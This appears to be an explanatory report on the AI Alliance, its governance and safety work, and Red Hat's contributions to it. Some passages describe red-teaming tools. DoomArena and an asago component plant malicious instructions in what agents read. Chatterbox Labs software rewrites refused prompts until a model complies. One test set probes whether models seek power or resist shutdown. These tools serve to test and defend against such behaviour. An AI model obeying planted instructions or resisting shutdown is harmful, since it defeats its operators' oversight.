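# Red Hat and the AI Alliance

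## What is the AI Alliance, and who set it up?

The AI Alliance is a coalition of companies, universities, research institutes and public agencies that promotes open artificial intelligence, meaning models, data and tools that outsiders can download and build on. IBM and Meta, the owner of Facebook, launched it on 5 December 2023. By 2026 it had more than 200 member organisations and had become two American non-profits, a charity for research and education and a trade association for advocacy. Red Hat, an open-source software company that IBM owns, was a founding member and was named in the launch announcement.

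### Red Hat and its owner

Red Hat makes its money from software that anyone may copy for free. Its best-known products are Red Hat Enterprise Linux, a version of the Linux operating system for company servers, and OpenShift, a platform for running applications across many machines. It also sells software for running AI models. Programmers inside and outside the company write the code in public projects, its "upstream communities", under licences that let anyone use, change and redistribute it. Red Hat then picks a version, tests it, certifies it with hardware makers and sells subscriptions that include years of security fixes and access to engineers when something breaks. A bank could run the free code without paying, but it would have to maintain that code itself.

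IBM, one of the two companies that convened the Alliance, bought Red Hat in July 2019 for about $34 billion. Red Hat kept its own name, products and chief executive, but because it is an IBM subsidiary, its decision to join is weak evidence of outside support for IBM's project. Red Hat also has a commercial reason to favour open models. Customers can run a model they have downloaded on Red Hat's software, but Red Hat has less to sell when a developer offers a model only as an online service.

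### Open weights and open source AI

A trained AI model consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Users can keep their copy on a private machine and train it further for a special purpose, and the developer cannot take that copy back.

A programmer who has the source code of an ordinary program can read it and rebuild the program from it. Nobody can read a model's weights to learn how it was made, and rebuilding the model requires the training data and training code, which developers often keep private. People therefore disagree about the term "open source AI". In ordinary software, open source means that anyone may use, study, change and share the program, and the disagreement is over how much of a model its developer must release before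 the same is true of AI.

*Champion for Openness*, an article on the Alliance's launch from the education company DeepLearning.AI, criticises the Alliance for never clearly defining which degree of openness it meant by "open". The article places GPT-4 and Gemini at the closed end of a range. It treats Meta's Llama 2 as semi-open, because the most widely used applications need a special licence from Meta. Models under standard open-source licences, such as Apache and MIT, are more open, and releases that include the code to train the model from scratch are more open still.

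The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that has long decided which software licences count as open source, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the data itself. Some open-source developers thought this too lax. Meta, whose Llama licences don't meet the definition, disagreed with it and kept calling its models open source. If the AI Alliance had insisted on a strict definition in 2023, it would have had trouble keeping Meta as a co-founder.

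The dispute is about safety as well as words. Developers of closed models say that restricting access keeps dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. Advocates of openness answer that more people can find and fix faults in a model they can examine. Both can be right about different risks. Outside researchers do find faults in open models, but a user with the weights can also remove the safeguards through further training, and the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

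### The launch of December 2023

The full list of the AI Alliance's founding members and collaborators has 57 names, including IBM and Meta, though the launch announcement rounds this to "over 50". Twenty-five are companies, and about 20 are universities or institutes attached to them, including Yale, Imperial College London, Keio University and the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. The rest include public bodies such as NASA and the US National Science Foundation, the physics laboratory CERN, and non-profits such as the Linux Foundation and MLCommons, which runs industry benchmarks. IBM and Red Hat are listed separately.

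The leading developers of closed models stayed out. *IBM, Meta form AI Alliance with broad group of companies, universities* (2023), on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, noted that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were absent. ITPro pointed out the absence of two of them in its headline, *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* Darío Gil, then head of IBM's research laboratory, complained to Fortune that a "very small number of institutions" had dominated the past year's conversation about AI. He replied "You know who" when asked to name them, according to *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (Weiss, 2023).

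The Alliance's membership only partly matched the divide between open and closed developers. *Champion for Openness* points out that the makers of Mistral and GPT Neo, whose licences were more permissive than Llama 2's, were missing, as were Apple and Google, which had released some of their work as open source. Commercial interests explain part of the membership. Members that design AI chips, including AMD, Intel and Cerebras, compete with Nvidia, which dominated that market and was not a member. Meta and IBM were both trying to catch up with OpenAI in public attention. The companies were promoting an arrangement of the industry that suited them, though this does not make the stated aims insincere, and the universities had no such stake.

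The announcement lists six objectives. In plain words, the members would:

1. build benchmarks, standards and tools for evaluating AI systems, along with a catalogue of vetted safety, security and trust tools, and persuade developers to use them;
2. advance open foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt), including models for many languages, for images and sound as well as text, and for science;
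3. improve the software that lets AI run on a variety of specialised chips;
4. support teaching and academic research, so that students and researchers could contribute to models and tools;
5. produce material for the public and policymakers on the benefits and risks of AI and on "precision regulation", IBM's term for rules aimed at particular uses of AI and not at the technology as such;
6. encourage safe open development through new initiatives, and hold events to show how members were using open technology.

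Safety is the first objective on the list, and the Alliance later gave that work to a trust and safety group. The Alliance's lobbying grew out of the fifth objective, which *Champion for Openness* bluntly paraphrased as a plan to "educate and lobby policymakers". No objective has a budget, a deadline or a named member responsible for it, so it is hard to say whether the Alliance has met any of them. The roughly $100 million over five years for university AI research that Gil mentioned to Weiss was IBM's own commitment, not an Alliance fund. Red Hat offered a supportive statement from its chief executive and some pledges about its upstream communities, which SiliconANGLE (2023) reported on launch day.

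To run the Alliance, the founders promised member working groups for each main subject, a governing board, and a technical oversight committee that would set standards and guidelines for projects. They had not yet designed any of these bodies, and Gil told Weiss that the details were still under discussion and that the structure might lead to an external non-profit.

### Two non-profits

Incorporation took eighteen months. The AI Alliance (2025) announced on 20 June 2025 that it had incorporated as two closely linked organisations, classed under US tax law as a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(6). The 501(c)(3), now called the AI Alliance Community (the Community), is a research and education charity. It can receive tax-deductible donations but may do only limited lobbying. The 501(c)(6), the Association, is a trade association whose members pay dues and are free to fund lobbying. The AI Alliance says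 the Community works on open data, evaluation, safety research and education, while the Association builds open source agents, models and applications and advocates for them with industry and government.

The 2025 announcement called the Community a "registered 501(c)(3)", which was premature if it meant that the Internal Revenue Service had recognized it. According to a notice on the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page, the application was still pending as of November 2026, and whether donations are tax-deductible depends on the outcome.

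At incorporation, IBM and Meta held the chairs of both boards. Anthony Annunziata, IBM's director of AI open innovation, represented the company on each. The AI Conference's speaker biography, *Anthony Annunziata*, credits him with leading the creation of the Alliance with Meta. Meta was to send a representative, whom the announcement did not name. Below the boards, a steering committee from 20 member organisations continued to oversee the projects. It is the closest equivalent to the technical committee that the founders had promised.

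Nobody seems ever to have been publicly named to Meta's two seats. In April 2026 the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still marked both "To be announced", and by August it had dropped them. Annunziata, who was chairman of the Community's board and the only named director of the Association, stayed on the page longer. By 29 November 2026 it no longer listed Annunziata as a director of either.

| Date | The Community's board | The Association's board |
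|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | IBM and Meta (co-chairs), BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons, ETH Zurich | IBM and Meta (co-chairs), Aitomatic, ServiceNow |
| April 2026 | IBM, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons; Meta and ETH Zurich to be announced | IBM, Aitomatic, ServiceNow; Meta to be announced |
| August 2026 | IBM (chairman), Aitomatic, AMI Labs, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons | IBM |
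| 29 November 2026 | Aitomatic, AMI Labs, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons | no names |

Neither convener has a listed board seat any more, and the Alliance gave no reason on the page. The page lists no directors for the Association, the body that lobbies, though this may only mean that new ones have yet to be announced. The director from AMI Labs is Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who co-founded the company after leaving Meta and is also the Alliance's chief science advisor. Red Hat has no director on any of the four lists.

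A company can lose its board seat and remain in the AI Alliance. In July 2026 the Alliance still listed IBM, Meta and Red Hat as members on the Association's page. IBM co-hosted an Alliance meeting at its New York offices in October 2026, and the Alliance's lead for Europe works from IBM's research laboratory in Zurich.

The Alliance counted more than 180 member organisations at incorporation. Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*, an invitation to a briefing in 2026, gives 205 members in 29 countries and more than 30 open projects. The membership totals measure reach better than effort, because they count an organisation that has only lent its name the same as one that has provided engineers.

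### Project Tapestry

In a release of 8 April, the AI Alliance (2026) launched its most ambitious undertaking, Project Tapestry, a plan to train a shared open model across institutions that keep their own data. Each site trains a copy of the model on its local data and sends only the updated weights to a central point, which merges them and returns the result. Partners may then build derivatives that they own outright. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, the first milestone, completed on 1 September, joined sites in India, Australia and the United States, and no training data left its site. The Alliance also reported problems. When the sites merged their weights half as often, with total training unchanged, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing power than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and took in only a couple of its partner's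 updates. Further training on culturally specific text changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use, which is a problem because the project promises nations models aligned with their own cultures. The basic method does work at much larger scale. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes how three US nuclear weapons laboratories used it to continue training Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters, and later to train on proprietary data spread across the three sites. Those laboratories all answer to one government department, though, while Tapestry has to coordinate separate institutions in different jurisdictions. The Alliance planned to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to attempt a frontier-scale one no earlier than summer 2027, if it can find the computing power, data and capital. Its list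 of consortium partners includes Monash University, the Indian model developer BharatGen and the start-up Flower Labs, but not IBM, Meta or Red Hat.

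## What has the Alliance done on trust and safety?

The AI Alliance's trust and safety group has published an introductory guide, a survey of members and a partly finished collection of tools for testing AI systems. Most of the tools came from IBM, Meta or outside projects, and the group largely selected and explained them. Its work deals mainly with the harms that worry companies offering chatbots to customers.

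### The working groups

The AI Alliance started with two working groups, one on safety tools and one on policy advocacy. Its slide deck *Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative* (2025) lists six subjects it had by March 2025: skills and education, trust and safety, applications and tools, hardware, foundation models and data, and advocacy. Member organisations choose which of these to work on and can later change their choice. Organisations now need an invitation to become members, according to the AI Alliance's *Join our community*, while individuals can apply to join a working group through a form.

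IBM and Meta, the Alliance's two conveners, supplied nine of the eleven leads across four working groups, and Red Hat supplied none. Joe Spisak of Meta and Dean Wampler of IBM led trust and safety, according to the AI Alliance's *Trust & Safety Working Group* page. The Alliance's *Hardware Enablement Working Group* also listed one lead from each company, and its *Skills & Education Working Group* listed three from IBM and one from Meta. Its *Open Foundation Models and Data* listed one each from IBM, ServiceNow and Aitomatic.

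The trust and safety group met every other Thursday for half an hour, or about 13 hours a year. Members used the meetings to present their work to one another, so they had to do any writing and programming outside them. Few people seem to have been responsible for that work. For the group's main project, the AI Alliance listed two maintainers, Wampler and Jonathan Bnayahu, both from IBM, and added "More coming soon".

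### Evaluations and guardrails

Most of the group's work concerns evaluations, which measure how a model, or an application built on one, responds to inputs. To test a model for hate speech, for example, a developer can send it a fixed set of prompts likely to provoke it. A second program, often a small model trained for the purpose, labels each answer as hateful or not, and the score is the share of answers labeled hateful. The Alliance calls the code and data that run such a test an evaluator. A benchmark combines one or more evaluators, and a leaderboard shows how various models score.

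A guardrail does the same kind of labelling while the application runs. It checks the user's prompt before the model receives it and the model's answer before the user sees it, and blocks or replaces whatever breaks a rule. Meta's Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian are models that do this.

The AI Alliance's *Introduction to Trust and Safety*, part of its user guide, calls testing before release "offline" and checking during use "online", and notes that the same test can often work for both. The guide relies on testing and filtering because prevention doesn't work well enough. Developers can remove hateful text from the training data, and the model may still sometimes produce it.

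### The Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative

The group's largest project was an attempt to organize the many tests already available. The project's website, the AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety Evaluations* (2024), first appeared in October 2024, and the Alliance presented the project at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The AI Alliance's *Announcing the Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative (TSEI)* describes a four-part plan: a taxonomy of things worth testing, a catalogue of evaluators, a "reference stack" of software to run them, and leaderboards.

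The intended user was an application developer with little experience testing AI. A developer worried about hate speech would find it in the taxonomy, pick an evaluator, check a leaderboard for popular open models' results, and download a ready-made configuration to run the same test on a private model. The published parts don't yet connect in this way.

The AI Alliance called its taxonomy a "very rough and incomplete draft". It has ten main categories, most of which cover abilities such as reading comprehension, mathematics and programming. Hate speech has no heading of its own. The closest tests are ToxiGen, listed under bias detection, and RealToxicityPrompts, listed under fairness, although both measure whether a model produces toxic text. Some descriptions look like guesses based on the tests' names, and the beginners for whom the taxonomy was meant would be the least likely to notice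 the errors. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is listed as "general public question answering", and EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, is described as a test of equality and ethics.

The catalogue of evaluators is mostly an outline. The AI Alliance's *Evaluators and Benchmarks* directs developers for now to the catalogue of unitxt, a testing library from IBM Research, and then lists candidates that the Alliance might include. One candidate, Do-Not-Answer, comes from a university in Abu Dhabi and consists of prompts that a responsible model should refuse. Another, on social stigma, has only the note "TODO - description".

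The AI Alliance's reference stack is a selection of existing software, mainly unitxt and the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program from the research group EleutherAI. The Alliance had not settled on a monitoring tool. Its *Deployment of the Reference Stack Components* takes the installation commands from the Harness's own instructions, and the Alliance was still working on examples for the other components. A developer who follows the commands gets a working program that can run ToxiGen, but could have got it directly from EleutherAI.

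The AI Alliance's *SafetyBAT Leaderboard*, which was running before the Paris announcement, ranks safety benchmarks, not models, by how closely each agrees with an aggregate of many others. Two benchmarks agree if they put models in much the same order, so a developer can use the results to replace a slow or expensive test with a faster or cheaper one. The code on the AI Alliance's *safetybat* page is a copy of an IBM tool, and by August 2025 nobody had changed it for about nine months. For model scores, the AI Alliance's *Leaderboards* page links to boards run by others, such as Stanford University's AIR-Bench.

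The group later divided the work among separate projects. The AI Alliance's *The Evaluation Reference Stack* covers the software, Evaluation Is for Everyone is meant to help developers find the right tests, and a third project covers testing applications. Work on the original site continued for some time, with the last code change on 1 December 2025 and 38 issues open that month, according to *trust-safety-evals* on Good First Issue, a listing of open-source projects.

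A companion project, the AI Alliance's *Ranking AI Safety Priorities by Domain* (2024), made less progress. The plan was to ask specialists in finance, healthcare, education and law which safety problems mattered most in their fields. Seventeen organisations sponsored it, including the Cleveland Clinic, Columbia University and Red Hat. In January 2026 it was still at version 0.0.1, dated September 2024, and the Alliance listed the maintainers on the project's page as "Coming soon".

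The user guide is more complete. According to the AI Alliance's *Getting started with AI trust and safety*, it explains terms and summarises advice from the US standards agency NIST, Meta, the Mozilla Foundation and MLCommons, among others. It is a reasonable introduction for a software team new to the subject, and isn't presented as original research.

### The survey of members

At the end of 2024 the group surveyed Alliance members about how they handled safety, using a multiple-choice questionnaire that allowed more than one answer. It received 110 responses. *The State of Open Source AI Trust and Safety*, by Spisak, Greco and colleagues, reports the results. One of the paper's eleven contributors was from Red Hat.

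Respondents rated the importance of safety to their applications at about 8 out of 10 on average. Their main reasons were legal, followed by regulation and customer satisfaction. The law they thought about most was the EU's AI Act, wherever they were based. They mostly used AI for chatbots, coding assistants and summaries. Llama and OpenAI's GPT models were the most used, even though the GPT models are largely closed and the respondents were members of an alliance for open AI.

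Two thirds of respondents had never seen a use that was too risky to deploy, which Spisak and colleagues present as "running counter to many narratives". But the respondents were judging their own organisations' plans, and a model that is safe in a bank's summarising tool can be dangerous when other people use it. When asked what they lacked, respondents put better safety evaluations first, because they didn't trust the existing benchmarks. Automated red-teaming, in which software attacks a model to find its weaknesses, came second, and better guardrails third.

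These figures can't represent AI developers in general, or even the Alliance. Enterprises made up 19% of the membership but gave about half the responses, while start-ups made up 35% of the membership and a much smaller part of the sample. Large companies have legal departments, which may be why legal worries came first. The Alliance was also surveying its own members about a need it was already trying to meet, since the evaluations website had opened before the end of the year. The sample size is uncertain too, because the post gives it as 100 members in one place and 110 responses in another. Some members may have answered more than once, but Spisak and colleagues don't explain the difference.

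The last question asked what the survey had left out. Among the answers were autonomous agents and systemic risk.

### What "safety" means here

The user guide mainly covers "known harms", such as hate speech, bias, false statements and leaks of proprietary data. Spisak and colleagues recommend guardrails for much the same harms, and also for personal information and insecure code written by a model. Wampler's stated reason for taking on the group was that companies and consumers would not widely adopt AI they couldn't trust, which was as much a commercial concern as a protective one.

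Researchers who work on the gravest risks from AI start with different risks from those in the Alliance's guide. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, has separate sections on assessing dangerous capabilities and on loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged which risks would do the most severe harm over five years. Their top five were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Of these, only false information is a central concern of the Alliance's guide.

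The group considered catastrophic misuse. In *Evaluation of generative AI*, Spisak, Wampler and Bnayahu invited proposals for new tests on subjects including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, weapons acquisition and terrorism. They observed that specialists in these dangers had no central place to pool their ideas and were not working with AI developers. The survey report also recommends CyberSecEval 3, whose tests include whether a model can carry out a cyberattack on its own. But these are items on long lists, and the group didn't build a project around any of them. The Alliance's formal comments to NIST on the misuse of powerful models came from its policy group, according to the Alliance's *AI Policy Advocacy Working Group* page.

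The taxonomy includes two tests that bear on these graver risks, but misdescribes both. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) checks whether a model has knowledge that would help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems. The taxonomy lists it as a test of "document processing". The other test is a collection of questions that the AI company Anthropic had a model write, some of which probe whether a model seeks power or would resist being shut down. The taxonomy lists it as a test of coherence and relevance. Both are filed under reading comprehension, where a developer worried about weapons or loss of control is unlikely to look.

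DoomArena, a framework in the AI Alliance's catalogue of projects, tests the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools and websites. It slips malicious content into what an agent reads and records whether the attack succeeds. Such attacks are a serious problem for anyone using agents, but despite the framework's name, the danger it tests for comes from an outside attacker, not from the agent's own aims.

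The narrow meaning of safety suits the intended readers. A hospital that runs a chatbot needs to know whether it gives false answers or reveals patients' records, and can do little about biological weapons. The narrow meaning suits an alliance for open models less well, because a person who downloads a model to misuse it can leave off the guardrails, which are separate software, and train away the model's own safeguards. Spisak and colleagues included a paper on tamper-resistant safeguards in their reading list, but none of the group's listed projects addresses the problem.

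### From safety to software testing

By 2025 Wampler had moved on to the question of how to test AI applications. Wampler's *How Can We Test Enterprise AI Applications?* explains that programmers are used to software that always gives the same output for the same input, and many don't know how to test a program whose answers vary. The group's guide uses a healthcare chatbot as its example. Patients can ask for a repeat prescription in many ways, so the developer has the model only recognise the request, and the program then gives a fixed reply. To test the recognition step, the developer has a model write many versions of the request and a second model check them, then decides what success rate counts as a pass. Wampler calls this a "unit benchmark", after the unit tests that programmers write for small pieces of code.

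The method reduces the number of places where a model can produce harmful output. In Wampler's *AI Testing Lightning Talk*, the same chatbot tells some callers to hang up and dial 911. Still, the method is mainly a way to make software reliable, and it became the group's main work. In June 2026, the AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety Evaluation Projects* page listed developer testing as the current focus. By then the Alliance's guide had grown to cover agents, under the title *Testing Generative AI Agent Applications*. It was still marked as a work in progress in May.

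There is little other sign of trust and safety work in 2026. In April the Alliance announced CUBE, a project on benchmarks for agents, but at least six of its blog posts between April and November were about Project Tapestry. In August it summarised its direction in four points, none about safety. Wampler had become head of technology by then, and the Alliance listed staff for Europe, partnerships, marketing, growth, communications and finance, but nobody for trust and safety. The group's page still gave fortnightly meeting times in December 2025, but it is unclear whether the meetings have continued. The Alliance still listed safety research among the Community's tasks in November 2026.

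## What has Red Hat contributed to the Alliance?

Red Hat's largest traceable contribution to the AI Alliance is software and support for eight university research projects in 2025 and 2026. It also provided a contributor to the survey of members, a toolkit called TrustyAI and some demonstration code. Its most specific pledge on launch day was to make one of its public projects a platform for the Alliance's models, but this has had no visible result. Most of Red Hat's work on AI safety since late 2025 has been outside the Alliance.

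### The launch-day pledges

In a post for Red Hat on launch day, company executive Steven Huels pledged that Red Hat's upstream communities, including Open Data Hub, would serve as "an integration platform for models coming through the alliance". He also pledged to make the company's OpenShift and OpenShift AI products available to Alliance members.

Open Data Hub is a public project that combines open-source machine learning tools so that a team can prepare data, train a model, put it into use and watch how it performs on one system. Red Hat builds OpenShift AI, a supported product, from it. IBM (2025) describes OpenShift AI as a platform for deploying, serving and monitoring models. It runs on OpenShift, Red Hat's general platform for applications.

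Huels didn't explain what an integration platform would do. Presumably, Red Hat would help package the Alliance's models for Open Data Hub and test them there, so that each user wouldn't have to. The pledge about products is less clear, because anyone could already buy OpenShift and OpenShift AI, and Huels offered members no free or discounted terms.

In the AI Alliance's launch announcement, Red Hat's chief executive, Matt Hicks, called the Alliance a "visionary milestone" and spoke of a shared responsibility to shape the future, but he named no product, money or staff that Red Hat would contribute. The statement was still on the Alliance's home page in 2026. Most other members' statements were just as general. One exception was the statement by Orran Krieger, director of the Mass Open Cloud, a computing service for researchers operated by Boston University and Harvard. Krieger hoped that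 the service would give the Alliance's research and non-profit members cheap computing, and that members building new tools could test them with the service's users.

There is no public sign that Red Hat integrated any Alliance model into Open Data Hub. The AI Alliance's July 2025 list of priority projects includes models for chemistry and the semiconductor industry, but not Open Data Hub. Its deployment section, where such a platform would belong, contains only a guide to specialised AI chips. A member could still have used Open Data Hub for an Alliance model without telling anyone, since it can run models in common formats without any special arrangement. Red Hat's engineers may also have given members help that neither side publicised. But the pledge was for a shared platform, which should have had some public instructions for members.

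### Eight university projects

The pledge to make OpenShift and OpenShift AI available has produced more results, through the Mass Open Cloud. According to the AI Alliance, the cloud runs OpenShift for its users. Red Hat's partnership with the cloud predates the programme that used it. Red Hat Research's *AI Alliance launches to advance open, safe, responsible AI* (2023), published four days after the launch, mentions an existing partnership through which Red Hat supported the cloud.

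In 2025 the Mass Open Cloud, Red Hat and IBM Research joined the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government programme that gives academics computing power, data and AI tools. The National Science Foundation leads the pilot. Red Hat Research's *Submissions open for IBM-AI Alliance National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot Projects* (2025) invited proposals from 15 August to 1 October. The three organisations then chose eight projects, which were to start in December and end by 30 June 2026.

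The Mass Open Cloud supplied the machines, help for new users, and data on how the machines performed and how much power they used. Red Hat supplied its version of Linux and OpenShift AI, and IBM Research supplied models and tools. Red Hat Research's *Red Hat-IBM Research announce the selection of NAIRR Deep Partnership projects* (2025) describes the chosen projects:

| University | What the team set out to do |
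|---|---|
| Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute | Merge several specialised coding models into one |
| University of Georgia | Make AI-written software tests more like the ones developers write |
| Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute | Compress the working memory that a model builds up during long tasks |
| University of Illinois | Train large models on fewer AI chips by moving some data to ordinary memory |
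| University of Illinois | Keep files and records consistent even when an AI agent makes a mistake |
| Boston University | Build tools for examining the inner workings of models that handle images as well as text |
| University of Chicago | Extend a program that sends each prompt to the most suitable model, so that it also handles speech |
| Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute | Turn a tool that analyses measurements over time into an agent that can act on them |

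Two of these projects concern safety. The Boston team wanted to help researchers find out why a model fails and then correct it. The Illinois project aims to limit the damage when AI agents take wrong actions. Most of the others aim to make AI cheaper or more useful. The Chicago project extends software built around vLLM, a program for running models. Red Hat uses vLLM in its own products, so it could benefit directly from this work.

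The programme only partly matches Huels's pledge. It came almost two years after the launch, and it was for researchers in the NAIRR pilot, whether or not they belonged to the Alliance. However, five of the eight projects went to Rensselaer and Illinois, both founding members. None of the announcements includes the value of Red Hat's contribution.

It is also hard to say how much of this the Alliance caused. The Alliance says it brought the three organisations together, but Red Hat already worked with the Mass Open Cloud, and IBM owns Red Hat, so they had little need for the Alliance to connect them. The Alliance may have mattered more as a link to the National Science Foundation, another founding member. The foundation's director said in the Alliance's launch announcement that researchers would get the Alliance's tools through the NAIRR pilot, and in this case they did.

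### A contributor, a toolkit and some demonstrations

Florencio Cano is the Red Hat employee whose work for the Alliance is easiest to identify. Cano is one of eleven contributors to the survey report by Spisak and colleagues, alongside four people from IBM and two from Meta. The report doesn't list their individual contributions. Red Hat also sponsored the Alliance's stalled project to rank safety priorities by industry.

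Spisak and colleagues list TrustyAI as an open-source safety tool. Red Hat engineers started it as a toolkit for explaining and checking automated decisions. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of loan applications from men and 45% of those from women. TrustyAI can calculate the difference (15 percentage points) or the ratio (0.75), and can keep updating both while the bank uses the model. It can also estimate which facts about an applicant mattered most by changing them slightly and checking whether the decision changes.

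The bank still has to decide whether the model is fair. The gap might come from differences in applicants' incomes or from biased past decisions, and the bank can't tell which from the figures alone. These methods also work best on models that turn a short list of facts into a decision. They are less useful for chatbots, whose answers can't simply be counted as "approved" or "refused". Red Hat has since added tests and guardrails for language models.

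TrustyAI's tie to the Alliance is loose. The Alliance's *Our members are building the future of AI* lists it under Red Hat's logo as an "affiliated project". The same list includes Vicuna (a chatbot based on Llama 2) and a tool for measuring AI's energy use, so affiliated projects evidently didn't have to be made for the Alliance. TrustyAI isn't on the Alliance's July 2025 list of priority projects, whose developers have to meet minimum requirements on licensing, transparency and openness to outside contributors.

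Red Hat has one entry on that list, as the principal developer of a set of demonstrations for Llama Stack. Llama Stack is software from Meta that gives developers a standard way to connect the parts of an AI application, such as the model, its tools and its safety tests. Red Hat's examples show how to run such applications on OpenShift and on Kubernetes, the open-source system that OpenShift is based on. They are useful to developers and also advertise Red Hat's platform. Red Hat had a reason to write them even without the Alliance, because it had a direct agreement with Meta, announced in 2025, to work together on Llama Stack and vLLM.

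### InstructLab

InstructLab, a joint project that IBM and Red Hat introduced in May 2024, would have suited the Alliance well because it let outsiders help improve an open model. Improving a model normally means retraining a separate copy, which is expensive, and the improvements stay in that copy. With InstructLab, the community would contribute training material, and the project would use it to build improved versions of the model at regular intervals (Red Hat, 2024).

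People could contribute without knowing how to train a model. They wrote a few example questions and answers, with a source document if the subject was factual, and added them to a shared tree of skills and knowledge. A larger "teacher" model then wrote many more examples in the same style, and the software filtered out the bad ones. The project trained one of IBM's open Granite models on the rest. The method depends heavily on the teacher, since any errors the filter misses become training data.

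Two members of the AI Alliance ran InstructLab, but the project has no apparent formal tie to the Alliance itself. It is missing from the Alliance's July 2025 list, and its front page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, doesn't mention the Alliance. It could still have had the looser affiliated status at some point.

In September 2025 the maintainers split up the project, moving the software for generating examples and for training into separate projects run by Red Hat's AI team. Most of the original code, including the shared tree, is now archived. InstructLab called this an "evolution" that would make the parts easier to maintain. The useful software survived, but the public effort to build a better model together seems to have ended. There had been some interest in that effort, since about 1,300 people or groups had made their own copies of the tree, the usual first step towards contributing.

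### Red Hat's formal standing

Red Hat is a founding member of the AI Alliance but holds no known office in it. No listed director on either board and no known working group lead has come from Red Hat. The Alliance's staff page from late 2026 lists seven people, none identified as being from Red Hat.

Red Hat could be one of the 20 organisations on the AI Alliance's steering committee, but the Alliance didn't name them when it incorporated in 2025. A seat would give Red Hat some say over the Alliance's projects.

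It is also unclear whether Red Hat pays dues to the Association, the Alliance's trade association. The Alliance offers four tiers of paid membership. Platinum members get a seat on the committee that steers policy, gold members get a vote for that committee, and silver members, companies with more than 100 people, get basic benefits such as events and working groups. The fourth tier, for start-ups and small firms, may be cheaper, but the Alliance publishes no prices. The Association's page names Red Hat among its "200+ member organizations", but that is the total for the whole Alliance, so the list doesn't show who pays.

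Companies join Project Tapestry through a separate letter of intent and not by paying dues, and Red Hat isn't among its listed partners.

### Safety work elsewhere

Red Hat has a more visible role in LF AI & Data, a branch of the Linux Foundation that hosts open-source AI projects. LF AI & Data's *Governing Board, Elected Officers, & Staff* lists Cara Delia of Red Hat as a board member and chair of the outreach committee, and IBM's Brad Topol as chair of the board. Red Hat does take offices in AI coalitions, but Delia's committee promotes the foundation's work, so her position is little evidence about Red Hat's work on safety.

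Red Hat also joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a separate coalition with a similar name. Nvidia launched it on 27 July 2026 to develop open tools for defending software and AI agents against attack. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) named Red Hat as a founding partner. The coalition now has more than 100 partners, so joining does little to distinguish Red Hat. However, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* credits IBM and Red Hat with contributing Lightwell, which supplies digitally signed fixes for open-source software. The signature lets users check who issued a fix and that nobody has altered it since. Lightwell protects the software around a model but does not affect how the model behaves. In September Nvidia handed the coalition over to the Linux Foundation. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) welcomed the move in *NVIDIA’s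 Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* because a single company had largely directed the coalition.

Red Hat's own safety engineering is more substantial. In December 2025 it bought Chatterbox Labs, which tests AI models for safety. Chatterbox's software starts with a prompt that a model should refuse, then keeps rewriting it until the model complies or the software runs out of rewrites. This may well catch a model that has only learned to refuse familiar wordings, which a fixed test would miss.

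Amazon used the software while developing its Nova models. According to Red Hat, Chatterbox Labs kept its test prompts from Amazon's developers so that they couldn't train the models to pass those particular tests. The two teams found that more capable models weren't always safer. They also had to watch for excessive caution, since a model that refuses to explain how to make an illegal weapon should still answer a student's chemistry question. The tests exposed weaknesses in early versions, which Amazon then worked on. Red Hat gives no failure rates from before or after, so the size of the improvement is unknown, and it has an interest in praising software it now owns. Red Hat plans to build the technology into its AI products.

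In 2026, Red Hat announced asago, an open-source project meant to turn a company's written rules about AI into tests and controls for a particular AI agent, a job that staff now do largely by hand. The name stands for AI Safety And Governance Orchestration, according to IT Brew's *Red Hat launches ‘asago’ open-source community*. One of the engineers behind the project is Stuart Battersby, the founder of Chatterbox Labs, who now works on AI safety at Red Hat.

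Take a bank whose policy forbids its customer service agent to reveal one customer's details to another. In the design that Red Hat describes, asago would:

1. read the policy and match the danger to an entry in IBM's Risk Atlas, a catalogue of AI risks;
2. look at what this agent can do, such as opening account records, and devise situations in which it might leak them;
3. run those situations through existing testing software, using made-up data;
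4. suggest a fix if the agent fails, at first usually a guardrail, and test the agent again.

The bank could also show an auditor a record linking each rule to its tests. But asago can't derive a test for a danger if nobody at the bank has written a rule about it. The project is also young. When it was announced, developers could try the part that reads policies and a separate tool that tests whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.

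The AI Alliance had set out to do something similar with its Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative, which was supposed to help developers turn a concern into a working test. In Red Hat's announcement, Battersby and a colleague, Alessandro Beltramo, argue that a new community was necessary because existing tools don't cover the steps between a written policy and a test. They don't mention the Alliance. Red Hat launched asago with ten partners, including Microsoft, Nvidia, the Alan Turing Institute and IBM Research, but not the AI Alliance.

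## Is the Alliance an industry lobby for open models?

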